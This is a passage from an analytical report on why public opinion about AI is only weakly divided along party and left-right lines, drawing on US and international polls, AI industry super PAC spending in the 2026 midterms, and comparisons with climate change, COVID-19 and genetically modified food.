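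Trust fell only slightly. People who read the strongest warning rated information from AI chatbots 0.10 standard deviations less reliable. Trusting a chatbot's answers is also different from thinking AI is safe. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked about fear of losing jobs to AI too, but did not include this among their main results. A conservative who thinks ChatGPT is woke may simply want a more conservative chatbot, and want it soon. Trump attacked woke AI in the same summer that his administration called for faster AI development.

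### Falling behind China

Competition with China is the argument most likely to bring Republicans' fears about AI into conflict with their other priorities. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. The argument doesn't seem to depend on much optimism about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, only 4% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats expected AI to have a positive impact on American competition with China, and about 3 in 10 in each party were unsure. The question is ambiguous, since a negative impact could mean that China wins or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. Still, people could support the race mainly because they fear losing it.

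Polls get quite different answers depending on what they put on the other side of the scale from safety.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation | 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety |
| Fox News, May 2026 | The public interest or innovation | 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the public interest |
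| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinating with other countries or acting independently | About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even at the risk of ceding the lead to China, or looser ones | A majority chose stricter rules, including more Republicans than opposed them |
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether slowing down is acceptable if it could mean falling behind | Respondents were split, with Trump voters more concerned to keep the lead |

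When a question sets safety against "innovation", the parties are 6 or 7 points apart, as in *Trump and AI* and the first of the two Fox News questions. When Fox asked the same voters about working with other countries, the gap was about 20 points. Innovation is a vague benefit that neither party is clearly identified with, whereas American independence from foreign governments is an old Republican theme. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* similarly found that people with internationalist attitudes preferred international to national regulation of AI, while people with more nationalist attitudes had almost no preference.

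The two polls on falling behind are harder to reconcile. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports the April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports the Politico poll, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Support was weaker in the Politico poll, although one might expect people to accept a larger sacrifice to avoid extinction than to get unspecified rules.

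The two polls' results may differ partly because Change Research asked about rules and Politico asked about slowing down. A voter can hope that strict rules will leave the American lead intact, but slowing down sounds like giving it up. Politico also asked whether the sacrifice was acceptable, while Change Research made people choose between two outcomes. Five months of argument about China may also have changed some minds. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different wording.

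An earlier Change Research survey suggests that mentioning China matters especially to Republicans. In March 2025, according to Swartz, majorities of every party wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, when the stated downside was losing the lead to China, Swartz says only that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Republican support may have fallen because the wording changed or because opinions shifted over the year. Most voters in 2025 also wanted to maintain the American lead, so many people evidently want both that and strict rules, and their answer depends on which one the pollster asks them to risk.

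### Government regulation

On regulation, conservatives' distrust of government competes with their distrust of AI. In a Politico poll published in May 2026, Trump voters were split over whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Only 13% of them said the federal government should stay out and let the market decide, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies. "Broad principles" is mild enough to attract people who would oppose almost any actual law, so the poll doesn't show how many Trump voters want tough rules.

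Republicans' usual preference for state over federal government also had little influence. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked which should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% of each party chose the states. Among Republicans, 47% chose the federal government and 37% were unsure, compared with 57% and 28% of Democrats. In Toscano and Stone's survey, most respondents agreed that states should be "free to regulate" AI, and presumably many of the Republicans who chose the federal government would agree too. The two views are compatible, but a politician could cite either one.

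*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that ideology didn't strongly predict any of the three preferences it studied: whether to prioritize safety or innovation, whether rules should be national or international, and whether government or industry should do the regulating. The researchers had expected people on the left to support government regulation more. How risky people considered AI mattered more than their ideology in whether they put safety first.

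### How opposite effects can cancel

Even if AI strongly divides people by their values, a poll that records only left and right might miss the division. Suppose cultural conservatism makes people more worried about AI, perhaps because they fear its effects on families and traditional ways of life, while economic conservatism makes people less worried because they trust markets to put AI to good use. In this invented example, half of the people who are liberal on both dimensions are worried, cultural conservatism raises that share by 15 percentage points, and economic conservatism lowers it by 15.

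| Views on culture | Views on the economy | Place on a left-right scale | Worried about AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | Liberal | Left | 50% |
| Conservative | Liberal | Middle | 65% |
| Liberal | Conservative | Middle | 35% |
| Conservative | Conservative | Right | 50% |

If the two mixed groups are the same size, 50% of people in the middle are worried too. The poll would then show no difference between left, middle and right, despite the 30-point gap between the two groups in the middle. If economic conservatism lowered the share who are worried by only 10 points, 55% of the right would be worried, and the poll would show a 5-point gap between left and right.

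The same thing happens with continuous scales. Let C be cultural conservatism and E economic conservatism, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Measure concern in standard deviations too, and suppose that:

concern = b × C − b × E + unrelated influences

A left-right scale that gives both dimensions equal weight is proportional to C + E. Its covariance with concern is b(1 + r) − b(1 + r), which is always zero. If measured separately, the two dimensions would together explain 2b²(1 − r) of the variation in concern. If b is 0.2, close to the largest coefficient Castelo and Ward found for conservatism, they would explain 8% when r is 0, 4% when r is 0.5 and 1.6% when r is 0.8.

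When cultural and economic views go together, most people are liberal on both or conservative on both, so the two effects cancel within each person and the left-right scale can hide much less disagreement about AI. Given the correlations Abramowitz found between Americans' views on different issues, the correlation between cultural and economic views, r, is probably well above zero. The left-right scale is therefore unlikely to hide a large ideological divide over AI, though it could hide a modest one.

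American studies have found parts of this pattern. Castelo and Ward found a slight link between unease about AI and conservatism, specifically social conservatism. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found that more religious people were more concerned about AI, but being a Republican or a Democrat predicted none of its four measures of attitudes to AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues linked both individualism and egalitarianism to support for using AI. Individualism is usually more common on the right and egalitarianism on the left, so the two effects would partly offset each other on a left-right scale.

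None of these findings directly compares cultural with economic conservatism. But *Conditional Values* (2026), a study based on the World Values Survey, treats economic fairness, social liberalism and a preference for order as separate predictors of attitudes to AI. It allows that people who value order may see AI either as a means of control or as a source of disruption.

A British survey by NatCen comes closest to a direct test. NatCen placed respondents on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian, which roughly measures how much they value order and authority. It then asked how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. Subtracting concern from benefit gives a score from −3 to +3. The table compares the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. A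 plus sign means the right-wing or authoritarian third was more favourable.

| Use of AI | Right minus left | Authoritarian minus libertarian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Facial recognition in policing | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Mental health chatbots | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Detecting cancer risk | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Large language models such as ChatGPT | +0.1 | +0.2 |
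| Robotic care assistants | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Driverless cars | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Right-wing and authoritarian views are linked to opposite opinions of AI only for robotic care assistants. For most other uses, both go with a more favourable opinion, so they would reinforce each other. The invented example therefore doesn't describe Britain well. After NatCen controlled for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, right-wing views still went with more favourable scores for every use except driverless cars, but most of the relationships were fairly weak.

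Attitudes to different uses of AI do cancel each other out. Authoritarians were much keener than libertarians on facial recognition by the police and clearly less keen on driverless cars. Their average score across all eight uses was only about 0.2 points higher. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* cites research by Asbrock and colleagues in which authoritarians also strongly favoured AI surveillance and were ambivalent about AI generally, though they slightly favoured driverless vehicles. A question about "AI" in general leaves respondents to decide which use to think about, and someone who supports its use by the police may oppose its use in cars.

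## Why has AI not become the cause of one party's coalition?

An issue can appeal to both sides and later become one party's cause. Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, yet Democrats and Republicans now disagree about climate change more than about almost anything else. In the intervening decades, environmentalists joined the Democratic coalition (the voters, interest groups, donors and activists who support the party), and the industries they opposed moved closer to the Republicans. By the end of 2026 nobody had brought AI into one party's coalition in this way, although several groups were trying.

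### How an issue comes to divide the parties

Edward Carmines and James Stimson gave the best-known account of this process in *Issue Evolution* (1989), a book about race in American politics. Party leaders and activists divide over an issue first. Voters then notice the difference, and it changes how much they like each party. Finally, party loyalties shift to match opinion on the issue. This can take decades, because most adults keep their party and much of the change comes from young people choosing differently from their parents.

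Civil rights followed this order. In the 1950s Republicans in Congress supported civil rights at least as often as Democrats, many of whom were southern segregationists. The elections of 1958 brought in liberal northern Democrats, and in 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater for president just after he voted against the Civil Rights Act.

The American National Election Studies asked which party was more likely to see that Black people got fair treatment in jobs and housing. In 1962, 23% said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans and 56% saw no difference, according to Thomas and Mary Edsall's *Chain Reaction* (1991). By late 1964, 60% said the Democrats and 7% the Republicans. Most voters saw a difference within two years, but white southerners took about thirty years to move to the Republican Party.

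Carmines and Stimson compare issues to species competing for limited public attention. They argue that most issues fade without changing the parties. On this view, it is normal that AI has not divided the parties, and a division would need more explanation.

David Karol's *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009) treats politicians as managers of a coalition who can change their party's position in three ways. They may follow a group that already supports them when its demands change, or take up a new group's demands to bring it in. When no organised group cares much about an issue, they can move quickly to wherever they see votes. Groups have influence because they supply money, volunteers and primary voters, which candidates for the nomination need long before the general public is paying attention.

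Some historians of the period think the parties' realignment on race began earlier than Carmines and Stimson say. Eric Schickler argues in *Racial Realignment* (2016) that Black voters and industrial unions were pushing northern Democrats towards civil rights from the late 1930s, a generation before the party's national leaders committed to the cause. If he is right, a partisan split over AI would appear among unions, churches and state parties before it appeared in presidential speeches.

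When Americans voted in November 2026, the parties had barely begun to settle their positions on AI, and leaders within each party still contradicted one another. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) argued in September that neither party had claimed the issue and that Democratic leaders were reluctant to, except in part on data centres. By the end of October, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Democrats had begun turning anxiety about AI into a theme for the next presidential race. A contested primary is a likely place for a party to settle its position, because the candidates compete for the same activists.

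### State legislators before ChatGPT

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 to study how politicians handled AI before the parties had positions on it. Replies came from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of those who answered and 54% of all legislators.

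| Legislators' answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | +6 |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% | +9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% | +29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% | +33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | +36 |
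| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% | +12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |

The sample contains only about 43 Democratic and 84 Republican legislators, so a gap between the parties has to reach roughly 18 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The gaps on formal regulation, police use and weapons are that large. The apparent agreement on ethical risks is much less certain, since a true gap of more than 20 points could produce the same answers. Legislators who reply to an email about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

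The researchers also followed four state laws through hearings and votes between 2019 and 2022 to find what set off partisan conflict. They identified four triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who turns up to argue, and which existing policy field the bill falls into.

In 2019, Idaho passed the first law on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the Republican sponsor argued instead that nobody could see inside the "black box". Supporters dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias but kept one that opened their workings to the public. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, had helped to draft it.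 Bail insurers lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had their own reasons to distrust the software.

Illinois gives the cleanest comparison because its legislators voted on two different policies for the same use of AI. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. A 2021 amendment required employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired if they relied on AI to choose whom to interview. A bloc of Republicans voted against it, even though another Republican had defended it in committee as a minimal burden.

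In Colorado, a 2021 bill on the use of AI to price insurance passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for large exemptions. A facial recognition bill the following year was more restrictive, yet it won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and the only two opposing witnesses came from the security industry and from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. The bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime. Researchers have called this kind of move "subsystem shopping", meaning that supporters place a bill in the least hostile policy field.

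*How New Issues Become Polarized* offers three reasons why this early agreement narrowed. AI became linked to subjects on which the parties already had positions, such as racial discrimination. AI developers, who had been poorly organised, learned to lobby. Legislators also moved from notices and consent forms to rules that would cost someone money. Some of the early agreement was only on the bills and not on their purpose, since a Republican could vote for a disclosure law to prevent stricter rules while a Democrat voted for it as a first step toward more regulation.

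This account is plausible, but its evidence ends before ChatGPT's release, so the narrowing is an inference from differences among a few early cases and from later events. The Colorado insurance bill combined a dispute about race, well-organised business opposition and an absence of academics, so that case can't show which factor mattered most. The study also covers only bills that became law, which leaves out any that failed because of partisan conflict.

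### Groups that pull each party both ways

The Republican coalition includes people who want opposite things from AI policy. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave millions to a committee supporting Donald Trump in 2024, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna later gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump committee. These donors want light regulation, while religious conservatives are much warier of AI. The Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, adopted a resolution in 2023 urging caution about AI to protect human dignity, and the Institute for Family Studies has campaigned to let states regulate it.

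Security hawks agree with the donors that the United States must stay ahead of China, but disagree with part of the industry about how. Many of them want tight limits on selling advanced chips to China, while the chip maker Nvidia wants to sell them. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to export one of its more powerful chips to China, and some Republicans were among those who objected.

Democrats have a similar problem with organised labour. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, twice persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill requiring a human in self-driving lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it both times. Building unions, however, want the work of constructing data centres. Democrats also cannot count on the Teamsters as firmly as they once did. The union's president spoke at the Republican convention in 2024, and the union endorsed neither candidate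 that year.

Environmentalists press Democrats to oppose new data centres, but the party's governors often welcome them. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups called for a national halt to new data centres. Earlier that year, Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, celebrated Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centres in his state.

Local opponents of data centres were the most successful of all these groups in 2026, winning 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But opponents who have blocked a data centre in their county have what they wanted and need nothing further from a national party. The wider discontent is harder to turn into a bill or pledge that a party could adopt. At a *Newsweek* webinar a week after the election, Andrew Mamo, who had advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan,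 said that voters were less angry about any one thing AI was doing than about a world that seemed to be spinning out of their control (Mills, 2026).

These divisions are deeper in the Republican coalition. Among Democrats, most unions, environmentalists and consumer groups want tighter limits on AI, though some building unions, donors and governors oppose them. Among Republicans, religious conservatives and populists want tighter limits, but they bring the party more votes than money, and the president and several of the largest donors oppose them. Karol's account suggests that Democrats would adopt the cause first, because fewer powerful groups in their coalition oppose it.

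### Which party the AI money backed

Most of the AI industry's open spending on the midterms went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs report their spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so anyone can see whom they supported.

Two prominent rival networks each have one committee for Democratic races and another for Republican ones. Leading the Future wants a single federal law that would override stricter state rules, and received $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $25 million from the Brockmans, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Public First, which is unrelated to the polling company of the same name, was set up to oppose it and gets most of its money from the AI company Anthropic and its employees. It says it wants stronger safety rules, although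 Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that some critics think those rules would help Anthropic's business.

The table shows the committees' spending for and against candidates, in millions of dollars. The American Mission figure comes from Citation Needed and the others from FEC records compiled by Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, up to 1 December 2026.

| Committee | Network | For Democrats | Against Democrats | For Republicans | Against Republicans |
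| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | 10.6 | 8.2 | 0 | 0 |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | 0 | 0 | 16.3 | 0 |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | 17.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Defending Our Values | Public First | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 28.5 | 8.2 | 25.8 | 1.4 |

The five committees spent nearly the same amount supporting Democrats as Republicans, but excluding one race, they spent $13.5 million supporting Democrats and $25.8 million supporting Republicans. That race was the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored New York's law on AI safety, was a candidate. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* puts that committee's spending supporting him at $15.0 million, and Transformer's *Think Big* puts the rival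 network's spending against him at $8.2 million.

Even the network that wants more regulation spent more on Republicans than on Democrats outside New York. It spent about $2.9 million supporting Democrats other than Bores, while Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* shows $7.0 million in support of Republicans. The two networks sometimes backed the same candidate. Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, received about $808,000 in support from Defending Our Values, and Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* records another $253,000 from American Mission. This spending did not show Oklahoma Republicans which side of the AI debate their party was on.

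The industry's network planned to work with both parties from the start. The FEC's table for 2025 lists $5.5 million for the network's Democratic arm and $5.25 million for its Republican arm. Both networks borrowed the approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, which rewarded friends and punished opponents in both parties in 2024. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter limits on such spending, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the midterms. It also concludes that the industry spent on sympathetic candidates regardless of party.

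Estimates of the totals differ. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts the industry side's spending at $27.9 million as of 6 November, also citing Transformer. That is less than Think Big and American Mission spent between them, so the higher figure is probably more accurate. Gage also puts spending by all the committees seeking tighter rules at $44.4 million, so the table leaves out a good deal of that spending.

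Other spending probably favoured Republicans. A former Trump aide planned a $100 million campaign for the administration's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Innovation Council Action, the group behind the campaign, reports under different rules from a super PAC and intended to judge lawmakers by their support for Trump's policies, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Meta put another $65 million into committees for state elections, which do not report to the FEC, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. The Brockmans gave as much to MAGA Inc. as to Leading the Future. Overall, the industry supported congressional candidates of both parties but favoured the president considerably more.

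AI committees also spent little on the races where voters of different parties were most likely to notice the money. Leading the Future reported to the FEC (2026) that it still had $51.1 million at the end of March. Yet Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the rest went to primaries and safe seats. A candidate who depends on AI money to win a primary has a reason not to campaign against the industry, but few voters will see that silence as a party position.

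Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom the AI committees supported lost, including Darline Graham, the Senate candidate who got all of Building the Future's money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency committees spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. But Republicans were losing all over the country, and Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks that anger over data centres helped Democrats in some important races. If party strategists agree, they have a reason to take up the issue whether or not Chow is right.

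### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when the public thinks that party handles it better. Republicans have usually owned crime, and Democrats health care. Neither party owned AI in 2026, and polls differed on which was slightly ahead.

In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 20% said Republicans were better on AI and 19% said Democrats were. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 33% thought both parties were inadequate and 24% saw little difference between them. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. The Republican lead in the first poll and the Democratic lead in the second are both well within sampling error.

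Two other September polls had conflicting results. Republicans were slightly ahead in the New York Times/Siena poll, while Democrats were well ahead in the Rasmussen Reports poll of 1,074 likely voters.

All four results could come from the same public. If AP-NORC had made the 39% of respondents who trusted neither party choose one, and they had split 55 to 45 for the Democrats, the Democratic lead would have grown from 2 points to about 6. With the opposite split, Republicans would have led by about 2. Making it harder to answer "neither" can therefore turn faint preferences into a lead in a poll that would otherwise mostly measure how many people are dissatisfied with both parties.

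Rasmussen's sample probably helped the Democrats too. Likely voters follow politics more closely than adults in general, and Democratic voters were more engaged in 2026. Rasmussen was also reporting a Democratic lead on national security, usually a Republican strength, so its respondents may have preferred Democrats on almost anything. It also asked them to choose between government regulation of AI and leaving AI to the free market, and 64% chose regulation. People who had just answered that question would be likely to judge the parties by their usual views on regulation. The New York Times/Siena result is harder to explain because its polls normally interview registered voters, who are somewhat less engaged than likely voters, but a lead that small may just be chance.

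AP-NORC's 23% and 21% match the shares who named each party on fair treatment for Black Americans in 1962. AP-NORC asked whom people trust, while the 1962 question was about what they thought a party would do, but in both cases the parties were level and most people picked neither. Voters' perceptions of the parties on race changed within two years, after party leaders visibly split. So the low numbers for AI show that neither party owned the issue in September 2026, but they are very weak evidence about 2028.

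### Climate change, COVID-19 and genetically modified food

Three earlier issues show that a party gap can grow quickly but does not always grow. The climate figures are rounded from Gallup data that Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analysed in *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011), and the others come from Pew Research Center. Phi is calculated as if the parties were equal in size.

| Statement | Date | Democrats agreeing | Republicans agreeing | Party gap | Phi |
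| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 2001 | 60% | 49% | +11 | 0.11 |
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 2010 | 70% | 30% | +40 | 0.40 |
| COVID-19 is a major threat to the health of the US population | March 2020 | 59% | 33% | +26 | 0.26 |
| COVID-19 is a major threat to the health of the US population | July 2020 | 85% | 46% | +39 | 0.41 |
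| Genetically modified foods are worse for health than other foods | 2016 | 40% | 39% | +1 | 0.01 |

The climate gap grew as each party's coalition took a side. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and the United Steelworkers formed an alliance in 2006, which brought part of the labour movement over to the environmentalists' side. Republicans were still divided in 2008, when their presidential candidate, John McCain, proposed limiting greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. The next year only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to create such a system, and conservative activists made opposition to it a test of loyalty. The oil and gas industry gave Republicans about 60% of its political donations in 1990 and almost 90% in 2012, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks such donations.

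The politics of AI resembles the early politics of climate change in several ways. The AI industry is rich and has a lot to lose from regulation, and the obvious remedies involve the federal government. About 64% of Leading the Future's spending in support of candidates went to Republicans, which is close to the oil industry's split in 1990. But no large oil company was funding a rival campaign to regulate oil, as Anthropic has done for AI. Religious conservatives also had few objections to the oil industry, so the Republican coalition had less internal resistance to siding with it.

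COVID-19 divided the parties much faster. They were already 26 points apart in the week Trump declared a national emergency. He had a personal stake in how serious the disease seemed, since he was running for re-election and had played it down. Within weeks, conservative groups were organising protests against lockdowns and churches were suing to stay open, while teachers' unions, who mostly support Democrats, urged caution about reopening schools. The change in the coalitions outlasted the emergency. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a vaccine critic from a famous Democratic family, endorsed Trump in 2024 and became his health secretary.

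Most of the conditions for such a fast split were missing for AI in 2026. Lockdowns and masks made everyone take a position every day, and masks made that position visible to strangers. Using a chatbot, or refusing to, doesn't signal a person's party in this way. But the president did have a stake in AI because he had promoted the industry. A serious accident would give him a reason to play down the danger and his opponents a reason to blame him. If AI ever divides the public within months, an event like that will probably be the cause.

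Public opinion on genetically modified food looks most like opinion on AI. Many people disliked modified food, in equal proportions in both parties. The share of Americans who thought it worse for their health rose to 49% by 2018 without either party making it a cause. The most active opponents came from the organic food movement, which leans left, but Democrats from farm states did not want to join them and Barack Obama's administration supported the technology. The main contest was instead between food companies and campaigners for labelling. In 2012 the companies narrowly defeated a labelling measure in California after spending more than $40 million against it.

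AI affects far more people's work than genetically modified crops did, and its critics include national politicians in both parties, so the comparison may not hold for long. The two issues also differ in how Congress dealt with state laws. In 2016 it passed a national labelling law that overrode a stricter one in Vermont. The Senate approved it by 63 votes to 30 and the House by 306 to 117, with support from both parties, and Obama signed it. Campaigners lost the state laws they had organised around, and food companies got a single rule they could accept. Congress tried twice in 2025 to override state laws on AI and failed both times, so states remained free to legislate and the dispute between the two sides continued.

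## Is the link as weak outside the United States?

American politics has only two large parties, a president who has sent mixed signals about AI, and an AI industry that funds candidates on both sides. If views on AI were clearly divided between left and right in countries without these features, American parties would be the most likely cause of the weak link. If the link is weak elsewhere too, the cause is probably AI itself or something that many countries share.

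Voters outside the United States also seem only weakly divided, although few surveys report views on AI by left-right position. Politicians in those countries are more divided than voters, along the usual left-right lines.

### An experiment in seven countries

The broadest test is *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for which Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

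Across all seven countries, people were 12.5 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, and 2.9 points more likely if governments would write the rules. The table shows each country's results alongside levels of concern from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report that did not cover China.

| Country | More concerned than excited, 2025 | Effect of aiming at safety | Effect of government writing the rules |
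| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 39% | +22 | +5 |
| Germany | 29% | +21 | +6 |
| United States | 50% | +17 | +3 |
| South Africa | 30% | +14 | −3 (not significant) |
| Brazil | 48% | +9 | −3 |
| India | 19% | +3 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |
| China | – | +1 (not significant) | +10 |

Attitudes to AI risk evidently depend a great deal on where people live. Being worried is also different from wanting caution, since Germans were much less concerned than Brazilians but favoured safety more strongly.

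To measure ideology, the researchers asked three questions, each with a seven-point scale:

- whether incomes should be more equal or depend more on individual effort
- whether business and industry should be publicly or privately owned
- whether governments should provide for everyone or people should provide for themselves

They averaged the answers and rounded the result, counting 1 to 3 as left, 4 as centre and 5 to 7 as right. This measure is close to what Ellis and Stimson call operational ideology, but it covers only economics, so someone who wants high taxes and strict immigration controls would count as left-wing.

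Left and right differed little in the proposals they chose, and they gave similar answers on whether AI needs regulation at all. On a seven-point scale, people on the left scored 0.09 higher than people in the centre and people on the right scored 0.04 lower, and both differences could easily be due to chance. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. The left-right comparison holds perceived risk constant, so it could leave out any effect of ideology that works through fear of AI. But the simple correlation between ideology and support for regulation was only 0.02.

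The correlation between right-wing economic views and seeing AI as a risk was 0.10, which means that economic views account for 1% of the variation in perceived risk. Even this small correlation may not reflect politics. The right-wing answer was at the high end of the scale on all three ideology questions, as was "always a risk" on the AI question, so people who habitually choose high numbers would create a small positive correlation.

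A bigger problem is that these figures pool all seven countries. A Chinese respondent who favours public ownership agrees with the ruling party, while an American who favours it is well to the left of most Democrats. If Chinese supporters of public ownership were relaxed about AI and American supporters were worried about it, the two patterns would partly cancel out. The experiment is good evidence against a strong left-right divide common to all seven countries, but much weaker evidence about any one of them.

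Pooling the countries may also distort the experiment's comparison by social position. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety by 8.5 points less than people with none of these. Some of that gap may be a difference between countries, because high earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, compared with about 13% in Britain and Germany.

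### Voters in Britain and the rest of Europe

In Britain, people on the right are slightly more relaxed about AI than people on the left, the opposite of what Castelo and Ward found among Americans. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) trace this mostly to differences in concern, because left and right see similar benefits. Their report, *BSA 42*, is the source of NatCen's scores for eight uses of AI. For example, 36% of the most left-wing third and 35% of the most right-wing third thought mental health chatbots beneficial, but 68% and 59%, respectively, were concerned about them. That 9-point gap gives a phi of about 0.09, even though the comparison leaves out the middle third.

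Support for regulating AI was equally high among left-wing and right-wing people. This is surprising, since the right usually favours less regulation, as American conservatives did in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey. Sippy and colleagues suggest that income and digital skills may matter more than politics. Party leaders may also have played a part. Britain's Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, so right-wing voters had seen a leader on their own side take the risks seriously.

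Many people in Britain are wary of AI, so indifference can't explain why political leaning and attitudes to AI risk are only weakly linked there. In an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people by King's College London, 41% said they were afraid of AI and 48% said they would rather avoid it.

There is less evidence on concern about AI in the rest of Europe. Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 people in 24 countries besides the United States in early 2025. Its chapter *Concern and excitement about AI* lists older people, women, people with less education and infrequent internet users as especially concerned. The list includes neither the left nor the right, although Pew asked about ideology everywhere except India, Indonesia and Kenya. This is only weak evidence that the left and right are equally concerned, because Pew might have left small differences in a few countries out of its key findings.

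Political differences are much clearer when people are asked who should regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people on the right were more likely to trust the United States to do it, as were Europeans who support right-wing populist parties. Those same Europeans were less likely than others to trust the European Union. In many countries, trust in one's own government on AI was related to party or to support for the governing coalition. In the United States, Republicans likewise trusted a Republican administration with AI more than Democrats did.

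### What should a chatbot be allowed to say?

Left and right disagree more consistently about how AI systems should behave than about how dangerous AI is. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey of 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much accuracy, safety, reducing bias, and promoting positive social values mattered to them when choosing an AI service.

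In both Germany and the United States, people further to the left gave more weight to accuracy, safety and reducing bias. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats rated all four features in the study as more important than other people did. "Safety" meant preventing the system from producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content. A person could want that from a chatbot without fearing mass unemployment or human extinction, so the study is weak evidence on whether the left worries more about AI.

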